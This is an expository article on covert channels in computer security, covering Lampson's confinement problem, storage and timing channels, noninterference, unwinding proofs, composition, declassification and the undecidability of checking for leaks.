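# Covert Channels and the Difficulty of Proving That a System Leaks Nothing

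## What a covert channel is

A covert channel is a path by which information passes between two parties through a mechanism not intended for communication, in violation of the security policy of the system they share. The security policy is the set of rules on who may learn what. Ordinary protection enforces those rules at the obvious places, such as when a program tries to open somebody else's file or send a message to a forbidden address. But two programs that are forbidden to exchange messages often still share a disk, a processor and a set of files, and one can signal the other by changing anything the other can detect. For example, one program can send a bit by either filling the disk or leaving space on it, and the other can read that bit by trying to save a file.

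### Lampson's confinement problem

The term "covert channel" comes from Butler Lampson's three-page article *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considered a customer who runs a borrowed program, which he called the service, on private data. The customer has no particular reason to trust the program's owner.

Designers already knew how to keep the service from accessing data that the customer had not given it. The service could still harm the customer in two ways. It might do its job badly, in which case the customer would have the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. Or it might do its job perfectly but also pass the input data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Confining a program means making this second outcome impossible. Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program, so the system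 running the program had to impose the constraint regardless of what the code contained.

To give a feel for the problem he listed the leaks he could think of, seven in all. The first four are crude:

- A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it.
- It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory.
- It can create a temporary file and give the owner access, so that the owner reads the data before the file disappears.
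- It can send the owner a message through the system's own message facility.

The other three are harder to stop. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the amount can encode something about the data. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. A service can also signal through the locks that keep two programs from using a file at once. Finally, it can vary the load on the machine by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program running at the same time can detect this from changes in the system's speed. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that information theory provides encodings that can send a message reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

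Lampson sorted these into three categories. Storage channels use anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He reserved the word "covert" for channels not meant to transfer information at all, such as the service's effect on system load.

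Lampson's rules for confinement assume that the confined program keeps no memory between calls. The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids it to call any other program. This is sufficient, but Lampson thought it quite impractical, because a program needs the supervisor for almost everything and even innocent requests to the supervisor can leak. The next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call others if each of them is also confined or is trusted. The supervisor can't be confined, so it has to be trusted, which means the whole argument assumes that it behaves correctly.

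Masking lets the customer determine everything the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels. This means the customer writes the bill, an arrangement Lampson compared to industrial purchase orders, where the vendor is free to refuse the job. The supervisor must then make the service's actual behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic.

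A supervisor can mask a channel only if someone has identified it first. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he conceded that there is not likely to be "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. To make what he called a plausibility argument, he treated his own examples as a complete list.

### One bit through three file locks

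The file-lock leak, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, shows how little a channel needs. Suppose the system prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it. The service may read certain files that its owner can write, but it has no permission to write anything, so it cannot leave data where the owner will find it.

It can, however, hold a file open, so the owner's program gets an error when it tries to open the same file for writing. The file now works as a yes-or-no variable that is true while a program holds it open and false while it is free. A program tests the variable by trying to open the file. An error means true, and if the file opens, the variable is false and the program closes the file at once.

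One such file is not enough, because the two programs run at their own pace. If the owner's program tests the file twice and gets an error both times, the service may have sent two 1s or may merely have been slow over a single 1. Lampson therefore used three files. The first, *data*, carries the bit. With *sendclock* the service signals that a bit is ready, and with *receiveclock* the owner's program signals that it has taken the bit. Starting with all three files free, the service sends a 1 like this:

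| Step | Program | Action | *data* | *sendclock* | *receiveclock* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Opens *data*, then opens *sendclock* | open | open | free |
| 2 | Owner's program | Finds *sendclock* open, tests *data*, records a 1, opens *receiveclock* | open | open | open |
| 3 | Service | Finds *receiveclock* open, closes *sendclock* | open | free | open |
| 4 | Owner's program | Finds *sendclock* free, closes *receiveclock* | open | free | free |
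| 5 | Service | Finds *receiveclock* free and can start on the next bit | open | free | free |

To send a 0, the service leaves *data* free in the first step, and the remaining steps are the same. The programs can repeat the cycle to send any number of bits. Both programs open only files they are allowed to open, so a permission check finds nothing wrong.

This leak is fairly easy to fix. When someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor can make a copy for the reader and let the write proceed, so the writer sees no error. Lampson thought the difficult part was realising that a lock is a kind of storage.

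The three-file arrangement is also quite general. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes a covert channel as a data variable and up to two synchronisation variables, one for each direction. The synchronising signals also carry information, and an observer may be unable to tell them from the data.

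### How the word changed

The file lock is a storage channel by Lampson's categories, and therefore not covert. That usage did not last. In 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* applied "covert" to both storage and timing channels, and noted in a footnote that this departed from Lampson. Kemmerer distinguished overt from covert channels by the kind of object that carries the information. Overt channels use things people normally regard as data containers, such as files and buffers, while covert channels use things that exist for some other purpose, such as file locks, device-busy flags, and the passing of time.

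Lampson's legitimate channels came to be treated separately from covert channels. *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (Millen, 1999) classed them as information hiding, where two parties may talk only about certain subjects and one of them hides forbidden content in the permitted talk. Millen's example was a message in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel of a picture, a technique usually called steganography. Usage still varies somewhat. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells Lampson's story and calls the bill itself a covert channel, which Lampson did not.

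Covert channels are usually divided into storage channels and timing channels. Kemmerer gave minimum conditions for each. A storage channel needs an attribute of a shared resource that the sender can change, a receiver that can detect the change, and a way for the two to keep in step. A timing channel also needs a shared attribute, but the receiver must have a clock or other time reference, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change in it. In Gligor's example of a timing channel, two programs take turns on one processor. The sender uses either a short or a long part of each turn, and the receiver reads the bit from how long it waits.

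According to Gligor, there is in theory no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels. If Lampson's programs share a clock and agree to exchange one bit every second, they no longer need *sendclock* and *receiveclock*, and on Gligor's account the storage channel has become a timing channel. Shen, Zhang and Qu (2022), in *MES-Attacks*, built timed channels from file locks and similar mechanisms on Windows and Linux, and reached about 13 kilobits a second between programs on one machine, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong.

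The division between storage and timing channels is still used because it matters to anyone attempting a proof. A storage channel uses state that a description of the system can list. For a timing channel, the proof has to account for small variations in how long everything takes. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason people consider timing channels harder.

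### High and Low

Whether a flow of information counts as covert depends on the policy as well as the mechanism. Gligor compares a policy that forbids all communication between two programs with one that lets messages pass from the less secret program to the more secret one. A flow in that direction violates only the first policy.

High is the name for the part of a system that holds the secret, and Low is the name for the part that must not learn it. The names come from military systems, in which a user cleared for Top Secret material must not pass it to a user with a lower clearance. In Lampson's story, the service is High because it has the customer's data, and the owner is Low. A phone can present the same problem. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) describes one app that handles private data but has no network access, and another that has network access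 but no private data. A covert channel from the first app to the second lets private data reach the network despite the restriction.

Millen first encountered covert channels just after he had proved mathematically that an experimental operating-system kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula rules, which govern what processes at each level of secrecy may read and write. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. Millen did not report any mistake in the proof. Access-control rules of this kind do not cover such a channel, so a system can satisfy all of them and still leak information.

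### Cooperating and innocent senders

The sender in a covert channel cooperates with the receiver. Security researchers often call the sending program a Trojan and the receiving one a spy. A side channel can use the same hardware, but the program that holds the secret leaks it unintentionally, as when an encryption routine's running time depends on its key. Writers differ on how the terms relate. Ge and colleagues treat the side channel as a special case of the covert channel, while the *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires two cooperating entities.

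A defence against a Trojan is stronger than a defence against accidental leaks. A Trojan can do whatever the victim would have done by accident, and it can also choose the encoding, repeat itself, correct errors and suit its timing to the receiver. Ge and colleagues conclude that a covert channel's capacity is an upper limit on what a side channel through the same mechanism can carry, and that closing the covert channel also closes the side channel. Closing the side channel does not necessarily close the covert channel. For example, programmers can write encryption code whose running time does not depend on the key. This prevents an honest program from leaking its key through timing, but a Trojan can still vary its own timing.

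The inference holds for only one channel at a time, so closing a timing channel to Trojans does not rule out leaks through a processor's power draw. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) draws the inference only for leaks through the same channel and treats signals in power draw as out of scope.

Buckley and colleagues recommend planning for a Trojan even when the software comes from a respectable supplier, because any sufficiently complex program that has not been proved correct may contain bugs that an attacker can use to turn it into one. In the Spectre attacks, attackers went further and assembled a Trojan out of fragments of innocent code.

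### Two questions

The first question about a system is whether it has a covert channel. Kemmerer's method uses a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. The analyst marks where an operation reads or modifies an attribute, and any attribute that High can modify and Low can read is a possible channel. Kemmerer said that the method raises confidence but does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel, so Lampson's concession still holds. Proving that a system has no channel has to start with a property such as noninterference, which requires that Low observes the same thing whatever High does and whatever data it holds.

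After finding a channel, an analyst needs to estimate how much information it can carry. Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, as a cheaper option for customers who can accept some leakage. Kemmerer observed that many channels are a necessary part of a system's normal operation, so the analyst measures the rate and then decides whether to block the channel, add noise or ignore it. The US government's current catalogue of security controls includes identifying potential storage and timing channels and then estimating their maximum bandwidth, in an item reproduced on CSF Tools' *SC-31* page.

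Even a low leak rate may be unacceptable. Millen pointed out that the most valuable secret on a machine is probably a 512-bit encryption key, which would take less than nine minutes to leak at one bit a second. Schroeder de Witt argues that even a single bit can do harm if the sender can work out which fact would be most damaging and the receiver knows which question the bit answers. That bit could reveal, for example, whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

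## Theory: how the absence of leakage is defined

The kernel that Millen had proved to obey the Bell-LaPadula rules still leaked information through the disk quota, because those rules cover only some of the ways information can move.

### What the access rules leave out

The Bell-LaPadula model divides a system into subjects, such as running programs, and objects, such as files, and gives each a security level. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) reduce the model's rules to two mottoes. "Read down" means a program may read only objects at its own level or below, and "write up" means it may write only to objects at its own level or above. Together, these rules stop a High program from copying a secret into a file that Low can read, even if the program is a Trojan.

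In the disk-quota channel, High creates and deletes High files, and Low tries to save a Low file. All these operations obey both rules. The information travels through the count of free disk blocks, which the kernel keeps for its own use and the model does not list as an object. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, traced a known weakness of the model to this kind of omission. The rules control flows through the listed objects but not through the kernel's internal tables. Two of the operations that Bell and LaPadula themselves specified for Multics, an early time-sharing system, leak for this reason. The model also never defines "read" and "write", so a perverse designer could swap their meanings and still satisfy the rules on paper.

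Listing the block count as an object would expose the problem, because no level for it would satisfy both "write up" and "read down". High's file operations change the count, so "write up" requires it to be at High's level or above. Low's attempt to save succeeds or fails depending on the count, so Low in effect reads it, and "read down" requires it to be at Low's level or below.

Rushby proved that the Bell-LaPadula rules guarantee security if permissions never change and three assumptions hold. First, the output of an operation must depend only on objects its user may read. Second, if the operation changes an object, the new value must also depend only on those objects. Third, the operation must change only objects its user may write. These assumptions apply to every piece of stored state that can affect an output, so verifying them requires checking much more than file accesses.

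### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what users can observe, without reference to any particular protection mechanism. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

They describe a system as a state machine with a set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions that users can perform. One function gives the next state after each action, and another gives what each user sees. In Rushby's version, which is used below, a user performs an action and receives a reply. The machine is deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always lead to the same states and replies.

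Now take any finite sequence of actions α, in which High and Low act in any order. Purging α means deleting all of High's actions and keeping Low's in their original order. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence α and every action *a* by Low:

*reply to a after α = reply to a after purge(α)*

Rushby treats the action *a* as an experiment that Low performs to learn about α. If no experiment can distinguish α from its purged version, Low cannot even tell whether High was active. The equation must hold for every α, so it covers every encoding a Trojan might use.

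The definition works only if secrets enter the system as High's actions, because deleting those actions does not remove a secret that is already in memory at the start. Brackin and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. The system description must also include everything that Low can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that it does, and remarked that users might get information in other ways, which they did not try to describe. For example, the proof covers reply times only if the description includes time.

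This dependence has caused problems in practice. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, recall that experts regularly found attacks on protocols that other experts had proved secure. In most cases both the proof and the attack were logically sound, and the weakness lay in something the system description omitted.

### The disk quota as a state machine

Suppose High and Low share a disk with two blocks. Let *h* be the number of blocks High holds and *l* the number Low holds, both 0 at the start. High can *grab* or *drop* a block, and Low can *save* or *delete* a one-block file. The policy lets information flow from Low to High, so only the replies Low receives matter.

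| Action | User | Shared disk | Separate quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *grab* | High | If *h* + *l* < 2, *h* rises by 1 | If *h* < 1, *h* rises by 1 |
| *drop* | High | If *h* > 0, *h* falls by 1 | The same |
| *save* | Low | If *h* + *l* < 2, *l* rises by 1 and the reply is "saved"; otherwise the reply is "full" | If *l* < 1, *l* rises by 1 and the reply is "saved"; otherwise the reply is "full" |
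| *delete* | Low | If *l* > 0, *l* falls by 1; the reply is always "done" | The same |

On the shared disk, let α be *grab*, *grab*. If Low then tries to *save*, the reply is "full". Purging α leaves the empty sequence, and the reply to *save* is then "saved". The replies differ, so the machine violates noninterference. The Trojan can use this difference to send bits to Low by filling the disk for a 1 and doing nothing for a 0.

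The repair is to give each user a fixed quota of one block. Trying out a few sequences no longer finds a difference, but the definition covers infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer's later work supplied a way to replace them with checks on single steps, called unwinding conditions. In Rushby's version, the analyst first chooses a "view" for Low, which is a rule for when two states look alike to Low. For the separate quotas, let two states look alike if they have the same *l*. Then there are three conditions to check:

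- **Output consistency:** if two states look alike, each of Low's actions gets the same reply in both. This holds because the replies depend only on *l*.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike and the same action takes place in both, the resulting states look alike. Low's actions change *l* by an amount that depends only on *l*, and High's actions leave *l* alone.
- **Local respect:** an action by High leads to a state that looks like the one before it. *Grab* and *drop* change only *h*.

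Comparing two copies of the machine, one running α and the other purge(α), shows why these conditions are enough. The copies start in the same state. When Low acts, both copies perform the action, and step consistency keeps their states looking alike to Low. When High acts, only the copy running α performs the action, and local respect ensures that its state looks the same to Low as before. The two copies therefore still look alike at the end, and output consistency means that Low gets the same reply from both. This argument works for sequences of every length, so checking the three conditions is sufficient. Proofs about real software, including the machine-checked proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, use conditions of this kind.

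The shared disk fails these checks. With the same view, output consistency fails, because the state with no blocks in use looks the same to Low as the state in which High holds both, yet *save* gets different replies in the two states. Adding the number of free blocks to Low's view restores output consistency but breaks local respect, because *grab* changes that number. No other view can pass all the checks, because that would prove a leaking machine secure.

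Choosing the view is the hard part on a real system. Rushby proved that every secure machine has a view that satisfies the conditions. In that view, two states are alike if no future sequence of actions would let Low tell them apart. But finding it means reasoning about all possible sequences again, which unwinding was supposed to avoid. Millen recalled that analysts who could not find the best view ended up with "formal flows", apparent channels that the system did not have. A failed check may therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong view.

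The repair also limits Low to one block, even when High needs none. The proof covers only what the machine's description includes. Millen mentions a known channel through the disk's moving arm, which the repaired system could still have because the description includes neither an arm nor a clock.

### Why one run cannot show a leak

Many security rules apply to one run of a system at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. A single run can violate this rule, and a monitor can detect when it does. Access control works the same way, since each operation either has the necessary permission or does not.

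Under noninterference, by contrast, whether a run is acceptable depends on what Low would have seen in a different run, where High did nothing. For example, the run *grab*, *grab*, *save* with the reply "full" is part of a leak on the shared disk, because Low would have received a different reply if High had done nothing. On a machine whose disk is permanently full, the same run is harmless, because Low gets the reply "full" whatever High does.

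Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a system's whole set of possible runs. They define an ordinary property as a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and it contains exactly the systems that the policy allows, each represented by its set of runs.

This limits what anyone can learn from logs. A complete log from the shared disk would record that High took two blocks it was entitled to, and that Low could not save a file because the disk was full. Both events are correct behaviour. To recognise the leak, an investigator has to know what would have happened if High had acted differently, which requires either another run or a description of the system. Two runs are enough to prove that a deterministic machine leaks, but a proof that it leaks nothing has to cover every pair of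 runs.

Some policy violations can be shown only by looking at more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and outputs one share per run. If the policy is that the system must never output all the shares, showing a violation may take *k* runs.

Testing may never establish whether a system leaks if the system is nondeterministic, meaning that it can behave in several ways on the same input. A common definition of the absence of leakage in such systems, generalised noninterference, requires that for any two possible runs there is a third with the High inputs of one and the Low events of the other, so that any High inputs are compatible with anything Low might see. A tester who has not seen the third run cannot tell whether it is impossible or has just not happened yet. Clarkson and Schneider proved that no finite set of partial runs can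 refute a condition of this type.

### Checking two copies at once

Verification tools mostly handle properties of single runs. Self-composition makes them usable for noninterference by combining two runs into one. The analyst writes the program twice and renames every variable in the second copy, so that *x* becomes *x′*. Noninterference then becomes a property of single runs of the combined program. If the Low variables of the two copies are equal at the start, they must be equal at the end, whatever secrets the copies hold.

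For example, suppose a program sets the Low variable *out* to 1 if *secret* is positive, and to 0 otherwise. Its copy does the same with *out′* and *secret′*. If *secret* is 5 and *secret′* is −5, *out* ends as 1 and *out′* as 0, so the check fails and the two values demonstrate the leak. If the program instead assigns *secret* − *secret* to *out*, the result is always 0 and the check succeeds. An analysis based only on which variables appear in which formula would report a formal flow here.

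For systems that run indefinitely, the two copies can run side by side. Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if at most *k* partial runs are always enough to exhibit a violation of a policy, checking the policy on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary property on *k* copies of the system. In the repaired quota machine, for example, if Low does the same things in both copies, *l* = *l′* remains true however High behaves in each. The unwinding proof used "same *l*" as its view. The combined system can be much larger than the original, since two copies of a machine with a million states have a trillion pairs of states.

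In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extended the method to conditions like generalised noninterference, where a proof has to show that another run exists. They used TLA, a logic for describing how systems change over time, because a TLA formula can describe a system as well as a property, so the claim to be proved can contain copies of the system. An earlier proof about a model of PharOS, a commercial system, had needed an extra variable to record the execution history. Their approach made a direct proof possible.

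The TLA tools are more useful for high-level designs than for code, and Lamport and Schneider wanted to know when an implementation keeps the security of its design.

### Correct code for a secure design

A specification usually leaves some choices open, and the programmer settles them. Computer scientists call this refinement. If a specification allows any integer as output, code that always returns 7 meets it, and so does code that returns a secret integer.

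Refinement preserves properties of single runs. If every run that the design allows is acceptable, then so is every run of the code, because the code's runs are a subset of the design's. This reasoning fails for leakage. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement, but it reveals the secret completely.

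*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) gives an extreme case. A system that can behave in any way is secure by this kind of definition, since nothing Low sees rules out anything High might have done. But a second system, which repeats each of High's inputs to Low one step later, correctly implements the first. The programmer opens a channel just by removing some of the permitted behaviour. McLean distinguishes this from the more familiar danger that an implementation adds details that create channels.

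Goguen and Meseguer suggested verifying a policy on a high-level specification and then showing, level by level, that the code implements it. Their machines are deterministic, so the specification leaves the programmer no choices that could introduce a leak. To keep this approach for nondeterministic systems, designers can require observational determinism, which means that any two runs that look alike to Low at the start must look alike to Low from then on. Refinement preserves this property because it only removes runs, and removing runs cannot create a pair that violates it.

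If Low can see the order in which a scheduler runs programs, observational determinism forbids that order from varying between runs, even if no secret affects the scheduler. Clarkson and Schneider consider such variation reasonable to allow.

### Secure parts, insecure whole

Engineers would like to prove a large system secure by proving each of its parts secure. McCullough, a co-author of *Romulus*, found that a system can be insecure even when every part is secure. *Romulus* discusses this problem for a definition called deducibility security, under which whatever Low sees must be consistent with every possible sequence of High inputs.

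Two small components are enough to show the failure. Call them A and B, and suppose they exchange messages over channels that Low cannot see. In each round:

1. B tosses a coin, writes the result as a bit *s*, and sends *s* to A.
2. A receives a secret bit *x* from a High user and tosses a coin of its own to get a bit *r*. It sends *r* to B and tells Low whether the number of 1s among *x*, *r* and *s* is odd.
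3. B tells Low whether the number of 1s among *r* and *s* is odd.

A is secure on its own because the coin *r* makes "odd" and "even" equally likely, whatever *x* and *s* are. B is also secure on its own, because the coin *s* hides *r*. But when the components work together, Low gets both answers, and they differ exactly when *x* is 1. For instance, if *x* is 1, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, A reports "even" and B reports "odd". Low therefore learns the secret in every round without error, even though each component still behaves as it does alone.

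This example works only if A and B send messages to each other. McCullough conjectured that noninterference survives composition when there is no such feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee proved it. They also showed how to preserve noninterference when connecting components with feedback.

McLean took several definitions and worked out whether connecting two systems that satisfy the same definition produces a system that also satisfies it. In a cascade, the first system sends its output to the second and receives nothing back.

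| Definition | Requirement | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible High history can occur with any possible Low history | Preserved | Preserved |
| Noninference | Deleting all High inputs and outputs from a run leaves a possible run | Preserved | Preserved |
| Generalised noninterference | Any High inputs can occur with any possible Low events | Preserved | Not in general |

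The definitions that still hold when systems are connected with feedback have drawbacks. Separability prevents Low from influencing High, even though most policies allow that influence. Noninference rejects harmless systems that produce High output without any High input, and accepts some systems in which extra High input affects what Low sees. McCullough's solution was restrictiveness, a stricter condition that still holds under general composition but that McLean considered more complicated than separability.

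The problem also affects definitions in practical use. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, shows that two programs can each satisfy the condition enforced by programming tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

### Systems that have to release something

Noninterference forbids any flow from High to Low, but many useful systems need one. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a public network. Messages enter on the "Red" side. Their contents pass through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass, because the network needs to read the addresses. The two parts rejoin on the "Black" side. Information must flow from Red to Black, but only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

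Under the Bell-LaPadula approach, designers handled such cases with trusted processes, which are exempt from the rules. According to Brackin and colleagues, the model had no standard rules for how these processes should behave. Goguen and Meseguer thought such exemptions unnecessarily dangerous and wanted a precise policy for every component. Such a policy lists the permitted flows. For example, High may send information to a downgrader, which may send it to Low, but High may not send it to Low directly. The downgrader performs declassification, the deliberate release of information derived from a secret.

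Plain purging gives the wrong answer for such a policy. In *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues describe a machine that stores one bit recording whether High has ever acted. Low sees the bit only after the downgrader performs a release action, which the policy is meant to allow. If High acts and the downgrader then releases the bit, Low sees 1. Purging High's action changes what Low sees to 0, so the machine fails the test.

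Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way to handle such policies in their original paper. Rushby calls it incorrect and says they recognised this in their next paper. Haigh and Young then changed which actions to purge. Their definition keeps a High action if the downgrader acts later, because the downgrader might have passed on information about it, and deletes all other High actions. For the sequence High, downgrader, High, it keeps the first High action and deletes the last.

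Rushby accepted this definition but argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong. One of its conditions applied to any "purgeable" action without specifying a sequence of actions, but whether an action can be purged depends on the actions that follow it. Rushby's own theorem keeps output consistency and local respect but weakens step consistency. What Low sees after an action may now depend on what the user who performed it could see beforehand, as well as on what Low could see. This lets a downgrader pass on information it can see. Rushby had a computer check the proof.

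The computer checked that the theorem followed from the definition, but it could not check whether the definition captured what people meant by security. Van der Meyden later found a problem with the definition. Suppose two High users each have a separate downgrader, and both downgraders report to Low. Each downgrader is allowed to know only what its own High user does, so neither can know which High user acted first. But Haigh and Young's purge keeps both High actions in their original order, so it accepts a machine that reveals the order to Low. Eggert and colleagues point out that Low then learns something the two downgraders could not work out even by pooling everything they are allowed to know.

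Van der Meyden's alternative, TA-security, tracks the most each user is permitted to know. When a user acts, anyone permitted to receive information from that user may learn that the action took place, along with everything the acting user was permitted to know at that moment. Low's observations may depend only on what Low is permitted to know. In the example, this is the same whichever High user acted first, so a machine that reveals the order to Low is not TA-secure.

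Even stricter definitions include TO-security, which lets a downgrader pass on only what it has observed, rather than everything it was entitled to know. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) puts five definitions in strict order, from plain purging, which accepts the fewest machines, to Haigh and Young's, which accepts the most. The same machine can therefore be provably secure under one definition and provably insecure under another. All five agree when the policy has no downgraders.

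These definitions restrict the route information takes but not its content. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Both are trusted components of the encryption device, and Eggert and colleagues assume they are simple enough to verify individually. If the bypass does not check the headers properly, a Trojan on the Red side can put secret text in them, and the system will still satisfy the flow policy.

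## Theory: what an algorithm can decide about leakage

A person had to choose Low's view to prove that the repaired disk quota leaks nothing. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it satisfies noninterference.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever. No algorithm does this correctly for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. A short construction shows that an algorithm that decided noninterference for every program would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

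Let *h* be a variable that holds a High secret, and let *l* be a variable whose final value Low can see. Take any program P that has no input and uses neither variable. Now write a second program, Q, which runs P and then copies the secret:

*P; l := h*

- If P halts, Q goes on to the copying step. Two runs with different secrets leave different values in *l*, so Q leaks.
- If P never halts, Q never reaches the copying step. Low sees the same thing whatever the secret is, so Q satisfies noninterference.

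Q therefore leaks exactly when P halts. If an algorithm could decide noninterference for all programs, running it on Q would show whether P halts. No algorithm can determine this for every P, so no algorithm can decide noninterference for all programs. Dam, in *Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations*, gives a version with parallel threads, in which one thread waits for P to finish before copying the secret. The same construction works for several other definitions of noninterference.

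Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers any question that depends only on what a program computes and whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. Whether the final value of *l* depends on *h* is such a question, so any automatic tool must fail on some programs, by running forever, accepting a program that leaks, or rejecting one that is secure.

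It may still be possible to prove a particular system secure. The separate disk quotas needed only three short checks. A builder who wants a proof can also avoid code whose behaviour is hard to predict, for example by giving every loop a fixed number of repetitions so the program always halts.

The theorem matters more to someone who has to judge other people's code. Lampson's confinement instead requires a proof about the supervisor, and the supervisor's designers can plan for that proof. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, considers screening downloaded programs much harder than helping a programmer write secure ones, because the source code is probably unavailable and there is no programmer to supply the information the tool needs.

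### Finite systems

The halting argument applies only to programs with unlimited memory. If a machine has a finite number of states, an algorithm can explore all of them.

Eggert and colleagues worked out how long it takes to check a machine against four definitions of noninterference. For plain purging, their algorithm runs two copies of the machine from the same starting state. Each of Low's actions moves both copies, while each of High's moves only one. The algorithm lists every pair of states the copies can reach, and the machine is secure if the two states in every pair look the same to Low.

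On the shared two-block disk, the search reaches a pair of states in which one disk is full and the other is empty, and Low can tell them apart with *save*. With separate quotas, the machine has four states, and the search reaches 8 of the 16 possible pairs. Low gets the same replies in both states of each of these 8 pairs, which proves the machine secure without anyone choosing a view.

When the policy includes a downgrader, the algorithm for Haigh and Young's definition looks for a High action that changes what Low sees, even though neither High nor anyone permitted to hear from High acts afterwards. For TA-security, it also swaps neighbouring actions by different users and checks whether Low can detect the order when it should not. The table gives the time for a machine with *s* states, *a* actions and *d* users:

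| Definition | Time needed grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Plain purging | *s*² × *a* × *d* |
| Haigh and Young's | *s*³ × *a*² × *d* |
| TA-security | *s*³ × *a*³ × *d* |
| TO-security | No algorithm exists |

The first three bounds are polynomial, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a problem is manageable. An earlier algorithm for Haigh and Young's definition took doubly exponential time.

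TO-security, which lets a downgrader pass on only what it has observed, is undecidable even for one fixed policy with four users. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, another problem that no algorithm can solve in general. The task is to determine, given two lists of words, whether picking the same positions from both lists in the same order can ever spell the same string. For example, if the first list is *a*, *bc* and the second is *ab*, *c*, picking position 1 and then position 2 spells *abc* from either list.

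Eggert and colleagues turn any such pair of lists into a finite machine. One user spells out a string. A second user secretly chooses a list and names positions in it, and a third sees the positions and announces the end. If the string matches the entries at those positions, a fourth user learns which list the second one chose. When the puzzle has a solution, the third user sees the same thing for both lists, so the fourth learns something the third could not have passed on. The machine is therefore insecure exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The machine has finitely many states, but the third user's record of observations can grow without limit, and the definition depends on the whole record.

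Leakage also becomes harder to decide when a finite machine is given an unlimited stack. Such a machine is called a pushdown system, and it can describe programs whose procedures call themselves. In *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties*, D'Souza, Holla and colleagues examined 14 conditions from which most definitions of noninterference are built. Algorithms can check all 14 on finite systems but none of them on pushdown systems. This does not immediately settle whether algorithms can check the full definitions on pushdown systems, since those definitions combine several of the conditions.

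D'Souza and colleagues also found a condition that is undecidable even for finite systems. It requires only that Low can never work out the exact sequence of High events. This is weaker than the usual definitions, so requiring less security can make a system harder to check.

### How many states a kilobyte has

Every real computer has finite memory, so the polynomial-time algorithms apply to it in principle. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a running time that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the amount of memory. One kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The algorithm for plain purging works with pairs of states, and there are 2^16384 of those.

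An unwinding proof avoids this growth because it covers many states at once. The proof for separate quotas relied on the fact that High's actions do not change Low's block count, and it would be the same length for a disk with a billion blocks.

### Type systems

Another way around the theorem is conservative analysis, which accepts only secure programs but may reject some of them. Its usual form for program code is a security type system. The programmer marks each variable as H, for High, or L, for Low, and a compiler applies three rules before the program runs:

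1. An expression counts as H if it contains any H variable, and otherwise as L.
2. The program may not assign an H expression to an L variable. This forbids *l := h*.
3. If a condition is H, the code that depends on it may not assign to an L variable. This forbids "if *h* is odd then *l := 1* else *l := 0*", which copies the last bit of *h* without assigning *h* to anything.

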